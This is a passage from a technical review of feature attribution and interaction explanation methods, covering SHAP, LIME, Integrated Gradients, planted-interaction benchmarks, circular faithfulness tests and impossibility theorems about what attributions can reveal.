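| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.63 | −19.14 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

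Adding interactions helps predict the outputs, especially in HotpotQA, where answers depend on several sentences at once. For reviews longer than a thousand words, the pair methods are too slow to run, and SPEX scores 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the Banzhaf value.

The perfect score on the shortest reviews is less impressive because SPEX had almost certainly been fitted to nearly every test mask. A review of 11 words has only 2,048 masked versions, and SPEX used about 16,000 model outputs for inputs of that size. Long inputs are a much harder test.

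Kang and colleagues also ran a removal test. They used each explanation to pick the r features whose joint removal should change the output most, then measured the actual change as a fraction of the original output. Interactions can affect which features those are. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a desk, a lamp or both are present, and adds 0.6 for a chair. With all three present, the Shapley values are 0.5 for the desk, 0.5 for the lamp and 0.6 for the chair. For r = 2, a reader who adds up these scores would remove the chair and one of the other objects, which lowers the output by only 0.6. From the dividends, the reader could correctly predict that removing the desk and the lamp lowers it by 1. On inputs too long for the pair methods, SPEX did better on this test than all the per-feature methods.

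Neither test can distinguish between two splits that reproduce the same outputs. SPEX describes the model with parity terms instead of dividends. Each parity term is added or subtracted depending on whether an even or odd number of a group's features are present. For g at (1, 1), this gives an average output of 2, plus 2 for the first feature, 0.5 for the second and 0.5 for the pair. The dividends are 3, 0 and 2, and the OR effects, which start from the full input, are 5, 2 and −2. All three splits have an R² of 1, and an analyst can convert any of them into the others.

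### Turning explanations into predictors

A set of scores for one input doesn't directly predict the model's output for another, so Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, build a predictor from many explanations. They represent an explanation method by one curve per feature, read each curve at the new input's value, add up the readings, and compare the total with the model's output on unseen data. They fit only a constant, so that a flexible learner can't make up for a poor explanation.

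Two of the methods Selbæk and Hammer test already produce curves. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when one feature is set to each possible value, and accumulated local effects add up the small changes in output within narrow ranges of a feature. To get curves from SHAP and LIME, they sort the training points into 20 bins by a feature's value and average that feature's scores in each bin.

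On 13 real datasets and four types of model, the average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for accumulated local effects, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. Shuffling the values along each curve brought all four scores below zero, so the predictors depend on what the explanations contain. Much of LIME's deficit came from the scale of its curves. When a regression rescaled the curves, LIME's score rose to 0.76, while SHAP's rose only to 0.82.

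The test leaves out most of what makes interactions difficult. For the model x1·x2 with independent features that average zero, the output at (2, 3) is 6 and SHAP gives each feature 3. At (2, −3), it gives each feature −3. The SHAP values for x1 average zero over all points with x1 = 2, and likewise at every other value of x1, so the curve for x1 is flat. The curve for x2 is flat for the same reason. A rule that gave x1 five sixths of every joint effect would produce the same flat curves. For the exclusive-or function, all the curves are flat and the R² is 0, even though AXE can identify the two features.

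Selbæk and Hammer also warn against an alternative test that predicts a new output by averaging the summed SHAP scores of nearby training points. Because SHAP satisfies completeness, each sum equals the model's output minus its average output. The individual scores therefore don't affect the prediction, and invented scores with the same totals would do equally well. Any test that uses only the total of an explanation satisfying completeness has the same weakness.

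They also used their approach to test older measures, deliberately damaging explanations and checking whether each measure detected the damage. Infidelity failed to detect the damage in shuffled explanations. Two measures that reward concentrating attribution on a few features rated damaged explanations above intact ones.

### Circular tests

A test that perturbs inputs always favours the explanation that minimises its error. Rawal and colleagues show that several familiar methods each minimise the error of a particular test. If a test compares the model with a linear approximation at random points near the input, and measures squared error, the best explanation is the one LIME computes. As the points move closer to the input, the best explanation approaches the gradient. If the test instead switches whole features on and off with suitable weights, the best explanation is the one SHAP computes.

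The model g shows how much this matters. The table gives the average squared error of four methods for three kinds of perturbation, and R² over all four masked inputs:

| Method | Scores for g | Lower one feature by a tiny amount δ | Remove one feature | Remove either feature or both | R² over all masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 7, 2 | 0 | 2 | 6.67 | −1 |
| Occlusion-1 | 5, 2 | 2δ² | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
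| Shapley value | 4, 1 | 5δ² | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.33, 0.67 | 4.44δ² | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Of the four methods, Gradient×Input does best on tiny changes but worst on every other test. Occlusion-1 is exactly right when one feature is removed, because it measures the effect of that removal. The Shapley value does best when the test includes joint removals. If the scores must also predict the joint removal exactly, the best possible pair is 4 and 1, the Shapley values.

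The same effect appears in the SPEX results. Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap differ mainly in how they weight the masked inputs. The test weights all masks equally, as Faith-Banzhaf does, so with enough data no other set of single-feature and pair scores could beat Faith-Banzhaf's. SHAP does poorly for a similar reason, although estimation errors probably contribute. Kang and colleagues note that Shapley values only need to add up to the output for the full input, not to predict the output for other masks.

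Fairwashing offers experimental evidence of circularity. The models that Slack and colleagues designed to fool LIME and SHAP also fooled the two perturbation measures in half of the comparisons, because these measures use the same kind of artificial inputs as LIME and SHAP.

AXE avoids this problem, but its definition also determines which method wins. A method that searched for the columns with the most informative neighbours would get the best possible score. It might choose a feature that the model never uses, if that feature is closely correlated with one the model does use. These circular tests are still useful when they match the purpose. Occlusion-1 should score best if the purpose is to find out what happens when a single feature is removed, but that result isn't general evidence of faithfulness.

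### Rules planted in small language models

Another way to test a method is to build a model whose interactions are known in advance. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) did this with artificial languages in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. They generated strings that followed a grammar, corrupted some of them slightly, and trained small networks to tell the grammatical strings from the corrupted ones until the networks made no errors. They reasoned that the networks must have learned the grammar, since only the grammar distinguishes the strings.

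In the first language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical, and the remaining symbols are random. The only planted interaction is between those two symbols. The second language, Dyck-2, consists of strings of correctly nested round and square brackets, so each opening bracket interacts with its closing bracket.

Their measure, the average relative rank, takes each symbol with a planted partner and ranks its interaction scores with all the other symbols. A value of 1 means that the partner always ranks highest, and random scores give about 0.5. They compared group ablation, which records the drop in output when both symbols are removed, with four methods for scoring groups:

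| Method | First language: zero baseline | Valid strings as baselines | Corrupted strings as baselines | Dyck-2: zero baseline | Bracket types swapped | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
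| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | – |

The baseline mattered at least as much as the method. In the first language, changing the baselines from valid strings to corrupted ones moved Archipelago from the lowest score to a perfect one, and Integrated Hessians from a perfect score to worse than chance. No method had a perfect score in either language with a baseline of zeros. The two Shapley-based indices were the most reliable, because they found the planted pairs with every baseline except zeros.

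The best baseline for Dyck-2 replaced each bracket with the other type, which keeps the nesting intact. An analyst with an unfamiliar model couldn't choose this baseline, because doing so requires knowing the grammar. Sampling the missing brackets from strings that match the remaining ones worked nearly as well and needs only data. However, Jumelet and Zuidema note that this is hard for more complex tasks.

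The rankings didn't hold for natural language. Jumelet and Zuidema took a RoBERTa model that judges whether English sentences are grammatical and checked whether each word interacted most with its parent in a syntax tree. With zeros as the baseline, the Shapley interaction index led with 0.75, and group ablation scored 0.70. With RoBERTa's padding token, group ablation led with 0.76. When they sampled the missing words from a joint distribution, group ablation fell to 0.49, the lowest of the three methods tested with that baseline. They hadn't planted any interactions in this model, so a low score could also mean that the model relies on something other than the syntax tree.

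Perfect accuracy on an artificial language also leaves open how the network handles a vector of zeros. Accuracy shows that the network follows the rule on strings, but the network was never trained on such a vector, and several of these methods depend on how it responds to one.

### Formulas with known effects

When the model is a formula, we know exactly what it computes. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 random formulas made of separate terms, such as x1 + e^(x4) + log(x1·x4) + x4/x1. They varied the number of features, the number of interactions and how many features each interaction involved. They also trained models with the same additive structure on real data, using a small network or a smooth curve for each term.

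The formula gives the contribution of each term, but the methods give a score for each feature. To compare them, Carmichael and Scheirer's MatchEffects algorithm links each term to the features it contains. For each linked group, it compares the sum of the terms' contributions with the sum of the method's scores. In x1·x2 + x3, it compares the sum of the scores for x1 and x2 with the value of x1·x2, and the score for x3 with the value of x3.

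On the random formulas, every method's error grew with the number of features and with the number and size of the interactions. The table shows results for some of the trained models, measured by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions are in the same proportions. MAPLE is another method that fits local linear models, and SHAPR estimates the conditional version of the Shapley value.

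| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices, networks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| FICO credit data, curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse than SHAP. This is probably because SHAPR's conditional values give credit to correlated features, while Carmichael and Scheirer's reference includes only what each term of the formula adds.

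The design of the comparison largely explains SHAP's success. Exact marginal Shapley values divide each effect entirely among the features in its linked group, so they add up to the group's true total however strongly the features interact. Any SHAP error in this test comes from estimating the values, not from the rule for dividing effects.

The test also doesn't check how a method divides credit within a group. In g, the terms 3·x1 and 2·x1²·x2 share a feature, so MatchEffects puts them in one group and compares the sum of the scores for x1 and x2 with 5. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both pass, but so would scores of 23 and −18.

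For each trained model, they measured how well each method's scores added up to the model's output, as a reconstruction test does, and correlated this with how closely the scores matched the true contributions. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across models. Each correlation covers only four or five methods, but the low values suggest that scores can predict the output well and still assign it to the wrong features.

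### Planted pairs in 2026 benchmarks

Selbæk and Hammer planted interactions to find out why SHAP did so well on their real datasets. Their artificial data have eight features and a target that combines an additive part with the products x1·x2, x3·x4 and 0.8·x5·x6. They can adjust the strength of the products and the correlation between the features separately. With independent features, the share of the signal's variance due to interactions is known exactly, and they varied it from zero to about three quarters.

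They also prove that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best additive approximation to a model. The variance this sum misses comes entirely from interactions, so no other additive explanation could recover it. Consistent with the theorem, SHAP scored slightly below partial dependence on all five designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, SHAP scored 0.096 higher than partial dependence and did better on 12 of 13.

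SHAP therefore leads because features are correlated, not because it handles interactions better. A second check supports this. When features were independent, letting a regression rescale the partial dependence curves changed the fit by at most 0.4% for three of the four model types, however strong the planted interactions were. The fourth, random forests, did slightly worse. At a correlation of 0.85, rescaling improved the fit by 4% to 59%. Without the planted designs, a reader of the real-data results could easily have concluded, wrongly, that SHAP handles interactions better.

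Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' synthetic framework, also from 2026, uses removal losses as its reference, so Occlusion-1 would match that reference exactly if it removed the same parts in the same way.

### Sharing a planted effect

Planting an interaction fixes which features take part in it. If a benchmark builder adds an unused third feature to g, any method that gives that feature a nonzero score is wrong, and so is any complete method whose scores don't add up to 5. Planted models can therefore test two of the three criteria, no outside allocation and complete allocation, on a trained network instead of deriving the result from a formula. Testing on a network is useful for methods such as Deep SHAP and the DeepLIFT rules, whose formulas cover only one layer.

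The size of a planted interaction depends on the baseline, even when the planted rule stays the same. For example, a perfect classifier for the first artificial language outputs 1 for valid strings and 0 for the rest. For a string that starts with "aa" and a baseline that starts with "bb", it outputs 1 with both symbols on, 0 with either one alone and 1 with neither, so the interaction effect is 2. If the baseline starts with "bc", the effect is 1. If it starts with "ab", the effect is 0, because the string and the baseline have the same first symbol.

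Once the baseline is fixed, the model's builder knows the size of the joint effect but still has to choose a rule for dividing it among the features. The method that uses the same rule then gets a perfect score.

If methods report interaction scores instead of feature scores, the same problem arises with higher-order interactions. When the builder plants x1·x2·x3 and the methods report only single features and pairs, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give different answers. The planted formula can't determine which answer is correct because it contains no pair effects.

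## Why methods that pass can still mislead

Many readers want to know what would happen if a feature changed a little. Attributions may contain no information about that, even when they meet all three criteria, with the right features credited and scores that add up.

### The same attributions for opposite slopes

Add one term to the running example:

h(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1²·x2 + 10·x1·(1 − x1), with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0).

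The new term is zero when x1 is 0 or 1, so the four masked outputs are still 0, 3, 0 and 5, and the Shapley values stay at 4 and 1. Integrated Gradients does use gradients between the baseline and the input, but the new term's slope falls steadily from 10 to −10 along that path, so its total contribution is zero. The Integrated Gradients attributions stay at 4.33 and 0.67.

At the input, however, the output's slope in x1 is 7 for g and −3 for h. Lowering x1 from 1 to 0.9 reduces g from 5 to 4.32 but raises h from 5 to 5.22. Someone who took the score of 4 to mean that raising x1 slightly would increase the output would be right about g but wrong about h.

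Replacing 10 with any number c changes the slope to 7 − c but leaves the attributions the same, so the attributions are compatible with every possible slope. Reporting the interaction separately doesn't help, because the dividends are still 3, 0 and 2.

The Taylor terms show what the attributions leave out. In g, the only term with x1 alone is 3·x1. In h there are two, 13·x1 and −10·x1², which equal 13 and −10 at the input and so also add up to 3. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give x1 this sum. The slope depends on the terms separately, because differentiation doubles the squared term's contribution. For h it is 13 − 20 + 4 = −3, where the 4 comes from the joint term.

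Gradient×Input counts terms this way, so it gives x1 a score of 7 in g and −3 in h. It fails the criteria for dividing up a prediction, but it can distinguish g from h, which the passing methods cannot.

A score of zero can be just as misleading. For the model 10·x1·(1 − x1) alone, x1 gets a score of zero at the input, although the output rises to 2.5 when x1 is 0.5.

### A theorem about guessing from attributions

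In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turn this kind of example into a general result. They ask whether a user can infer a model's behaviour near an input from the attributions alone.

They set the problem up as a hypothesis test about one feature. The two hypotheses describe how the output might vary over a range of values around the feature's actual value. For example, the null hypothesis could be that the output rises with a slope of 7, and the alternative that it falls with a slope of −3. The user sees the attributions and picks one hypothesis, perhaps partly at random.

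The user's specificity is the lowest probability, across all models that satisfy the null hypothesis, that the user accepts it. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the alternative hypothesis. A user who ignores the attributions and accepts the alternative with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1.

The theorem covers methods with two properties:

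- Complete: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over the baselines. With a single baseline, this is the usual completeness requirement.
- Linear: attributions add up when models do, so in a model of the form f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn), each feature's score comes from its own function. (Strictly, this step also needs the rule that unused features get zero.)

It also makes two assumptions. The first is that at least one baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about, since otherwise the attributions would depend directly on the model's behaviour in that range. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this second condition.

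Under these assumptions, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1, whatever rule the user applies to the attributions, so in the worst case the user does no better than guessing.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions. A small ReLU network can compute either of these functions:

- u(x1) = 4.5·x1 + 2.5·ReLU(x1 − 0.8)
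- v(x1) = 7·x1 − 10·ReLU(x1 − 0.8)

Between 0.8 and 1.2, u has a slope of 7 and v has a slope of −3. Both are 0 at the baseline of 0 and 5 at the input of 1. x1's score must therefore be 5 in each case to satisfy completeness.

The same construction works for other local behaviours. We can keep u and v as required inside the range and adjust them outside it until the difference between the prediction and the baseline average is the same for both. If the model has other features, we add the same functions of those features to u and v. By linearity, the other features' scores are then also equal.

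Suppose the user sees these attributions and picks the second description with probability q. The user is then right about v with probability q and about u with probability 1 − q. Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases, so they cannot exceed these two probabilities, and their sum is at most 1.

The theorem allows any model in a rich class, including pairs built to be confusing, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative about every trained network. Knowing more about the model can rule such pairs out. In a linear model, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the slope exactly. If the output is known to be monotonic in x1, the sign of a nonzero score gives the direction. In h, the output first rises and then falls, so neither shortcut works.

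### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on models trained on eight datasets. Their practical questions include which change would improve a person's outcome (recourse) and whether a model relies on a spurious feature. They report the results as ROC curves, which plot how often a test detects a real effect against how often it raises a false alarm. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to the diagonal line that random guessing would produce, so the theorem isn't only about contrived functions.

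They recommend deciding exactly what question the explanation has to answer, then running the model to answer it. For h, one extra run at x1 = 0.9 shows that a small reduction in x1 raises the output. This direct evaluation can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. They also prove a guarantee for it, but meeting that guarantee can take about 20,000 model evaluations.

Suppose a user wants to know what share of the possible changes within some range would improve an outcome. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 random evaluations are enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. Many attributions need a comparable number of evaluations. For example, computing exact Shapley values for 15 features requires 32,768 outputs.

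Direct evaluation also works where the gradient fails. Extrapolating the slope of −3 gives h = 6.5 at x1 = 0.5, but the actual output there is 4.5, lower than at the input. The gradient gives the right direction only for small reductions in x1. With x2 fixed at 1, h is above 5 only when x1 is between 0.625 and 1.

Random evaluations can miss behaviour that occurs only in a small part of the range. The user also has to decide which changes are realistic, and an attribution method's baseline doesn't determine that.

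### The reply that attributions answer a different question

One defense is that neither the Shapley value nor Integrated Gradients was meant to predict the effect of small changes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes Shapley values as contrastive explanations of why the output is f(x) rather than f(r), where the reference input r serves as the baseline.

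On this reading, the unchanged attributions are correct. Both g and h rise from 0 to 5 between the baseline and the input, and the task is to divide that rise among the features. The output's path between those two points matters only if it affects the shares, and the extra term in h doesn't affect them.

The reply works when the user wants to divide up a difference from a meaningful reference. For example, an insurer that charges a customer 500 dollars more than a standard customer may need to divide the 500 dollars among the customer's characteristics. How the price would change if the customer were one year younger is a separate question. The reply also works better for features that are either present or absent, such as words, because they have no slope that an attribution could get wrong.

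Explaining an output by comparing it with a reference is less convincing when the reference is an average. In the earlier data for g, where both features are 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the rest, the attributions explain why the output is 5 rather than the average of 2.5, although every output in the data is 0 or 5. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* makes the general point that it may be that nobody who understands the situation expects the average value.

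The reply also doesn't help with recourse. A rejected loan applicant usually can't move all the way to the baseline and needs to know what a feasible change would do. A bank that presents Shapley values as advice is using them to predict the effect of such a change, which, by the defender's own account, they don't measure.

### From 1,023 effects to ten scores

Even when features can only be on or off, attributions lose information. With ten features, an attribution method reduces 1,023 single-feature and interaction effects to ten scores. For the Shapley value, this leaves 1,013 independent ways to change the effects without changing any score. Together, all such changes form its null space.

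With two features, there are three effects and two scores, so the null space has only one dimension. Raising both single-feature effects by some amount and lowering the interaction effect by twice that amount leaves the Shapley values unchanged. The three models below all output 0 at the baseline and 5 at the input, and they all have Shapley values of 4 and 1:

| Single-feature effects | Interaction effect | Output with only the second feature on | Loss when the first feature is removed |
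|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 and −1 | 4 | −1 | 6 |

The first row is g. By itself, the second feature has no effect on the output in the first model, raises it in the second and lowers it in the third. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell which of these effects the feature has.

In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues treat the Shapley value as an orthogonal projection that keeps the part of a model that separate scores can represent. They compute a residual from the part it discards. A simple version of the idea uses each feature's score to predict the output when only that feature is on. For g, the scores are 4 and 1 but the actual outputs are 3 and 0, so both predictions are off by 1 because of the interaction. A residual can therefore show readers that the scores leave out part of the model's behavior.

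Scoring pairs as well as single features reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. For ten features, this gives 55 scores, which leave 968 dimensions of effects unrepresented.

### Dropping linearity

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) blame linearity for this problem and propose methods without it in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. They judge a method by how it ranks features, using a measure called inclusion AUC. An analyst starts with every feature absent, adds the features in order of their scores, highest first, and sums the outputs recorded after each step. A good ranking puts the features that raise the output most at the front. For g, adding x1 first gives 3 + 5 = 8, and adding x2 first gives 0 + 5 = 5.

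With only two features, the Shapley ranking always gets the best possible total, because the difference between the two Shapley values equals the difference between the model's output with only the first feature on and its output with only the second on. With three or more features, Li and colleagues prove that the Shapley ranking can miss the best total. They divide all possible rankings into at least two sets and show that, for any model and any of these sets, they can change the outputs on masked inputs so that the best ranking falls in that set while the Shapley values stay the same. The Shapley values therefore can't determine the best ranking in every case.

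They also used random search to find two four-player games that show how adding Shapley values can produce a bad ranking. In each game, the Shapley ranking gives the highest possible total, 10 in the first and 9 in the second. When the two games are added, linearity requires the Shapley values to be added too. The resulting ranking gives a total of −30, the worst of all 24 possible orders, while the best order gives 0.

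Their alternatives fit an additive model to the outputs on all masked inputs by choosing scores a_i and a constant b that minimise

Σ_S |b + Σ_{i ∈ S} a_i − f(x_S)|^p.

If p is 2, this gives the Banzhaf value, which is linear. A larger p puts more weight on the largest errors, and in the limit the method minimises only the largest error. With more than two features, every p above 1 other than 2 gives a nonlinear method. For g, they all give 4 and 1, so two features aren't enough to show the difference. These methods also don't satisfy completeness. Li and colleagues include one nonlinear method that does, the egalitarian least core, which limits how far any group's output can exceed the sum of its members' scores.

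One study compared six nonlinear methods with eleven linear ones, including the Shapley value, on 12 datasets, training a small set of boosted decision trees for each dataset and averaging the results over 100 inputs. A nonlinear method had the highest average on 10 of the 12 datasets. Some differences were large, such as 2.59 against 1.85 on a letter-recognition dataset, but six of the ten wins were by less than 2%. No method won on every dataset, but the most consistent one, with p = 5, beat every linear method on eight.

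This is reasonable evidence for nonlinear methods when the goal is to find the features that raise the output fastest. But the models were trees, so neural networks might give different results. The measure also ignores the size of the scores, which matters when a user has to divide a total among the features.

Any continuous rule, linear or not, that turns 1,023 effects into ten scores must give some different sets of effects the same scores, so linearity is not the cause of the information loss. A nonlinear method only changes which models get the same scores. All of these methods also depend entirely on outputs for masked inputs, so none can distinguish g from h.

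### Rankings of correlated features

The problems so far concern a single fixed model. A different one appears when someone retrains the model and the most important feature changes. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this can't always be avoided when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with each other. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, and define three properties:

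- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the prediction.

According to the theorem, no ranking has all three properties if the models have what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. Models have this property if, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher.

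The proof is by contradiction and starts with two such features, j and k, and a ranking that has all three properties. Because the ranking is complete, it puts one of them, say j, above the other. Because it is stable, it puts j above k for every model. But some model gives k the higher score, and a faithful ranking has to put k above j for that model. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

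The assumption is quite plausible for features that play the same role in the data. Swapping two such features in a trained model produces another model with the same expected error, but with the two features' scores exchanged. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, it is equally likely to produce either model.

The Shapley value satisfies both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. The earlier theorem limits what users can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy both, while the theorem by Caraker and colleagues would apply even if every score were exactly right.

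### Instability is not error

If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, the models 5·x1 and 5·x2 make the same prediction for every case in the data. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 5 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 5 for the second. The ranking reverses, but both attributions are correct because the models use different features and would give different outputs for the input (1, 0).

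Caraker and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen in practice. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, changing the random seed each time. The largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. Frequent reversals therefore require the features to be about equally useful as well as correlated.

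Reversals can also come from errors in estimating SHAP values. To separate the two causes, Caraker and colleagues retrained a neural network 20 times, and then kept one network fixed and estimated its SHAP values 20 times with different background samples. They called a pair unstable if its order changed in more than 10% of comparisons:

| What varied | Unstable pairs out of 435 |
|---|---|
| The network (20 retrained versions) | 380 |
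| 50 background samples, same network | 47 |
| 200 background samples, same network | 18 |

Most of the instability therefore came from retraining. Only the variation in the last two rows is error in explaining a particular model, and a larger background sample reduced it.

*Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found a similar problem with attributions for parts of a heartbeat. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds were all accurate, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. This low correlation doesn't by itself show that the attributions were wrong. The study cites the principle that functionally equivalent models should have similar attributions, but accurate models aren't necessarily equivalent. Like 5·x1 and 5·x2, they can agree on realistic inputs and differ on others.

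To get a stable ranking, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. In the theorem's terms, this gives up completeness. The order of the perimeter and area features still changed in about 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The rate was zero for averages of 50 models, but the team had trained only 50 models, so there was presumably only one such average and nothing to compare it with.

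Averaging also changes what the explanation is about. Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn. Their example is a lender that must tell rejected applicants the main reason for its decision. Income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, so the main reason may be income for one trained model and the debt ratio for the next. They suggest naming both as joint reasons, which would keep the stated reasons stable across models.

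But the lender rejected the applicant with one model. If that model relied on income and ignored the debt ratio, income is the accurate reason, even though a retrained model might have relied on another feature. The average is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which features predict default, because that question isn't about any single model.
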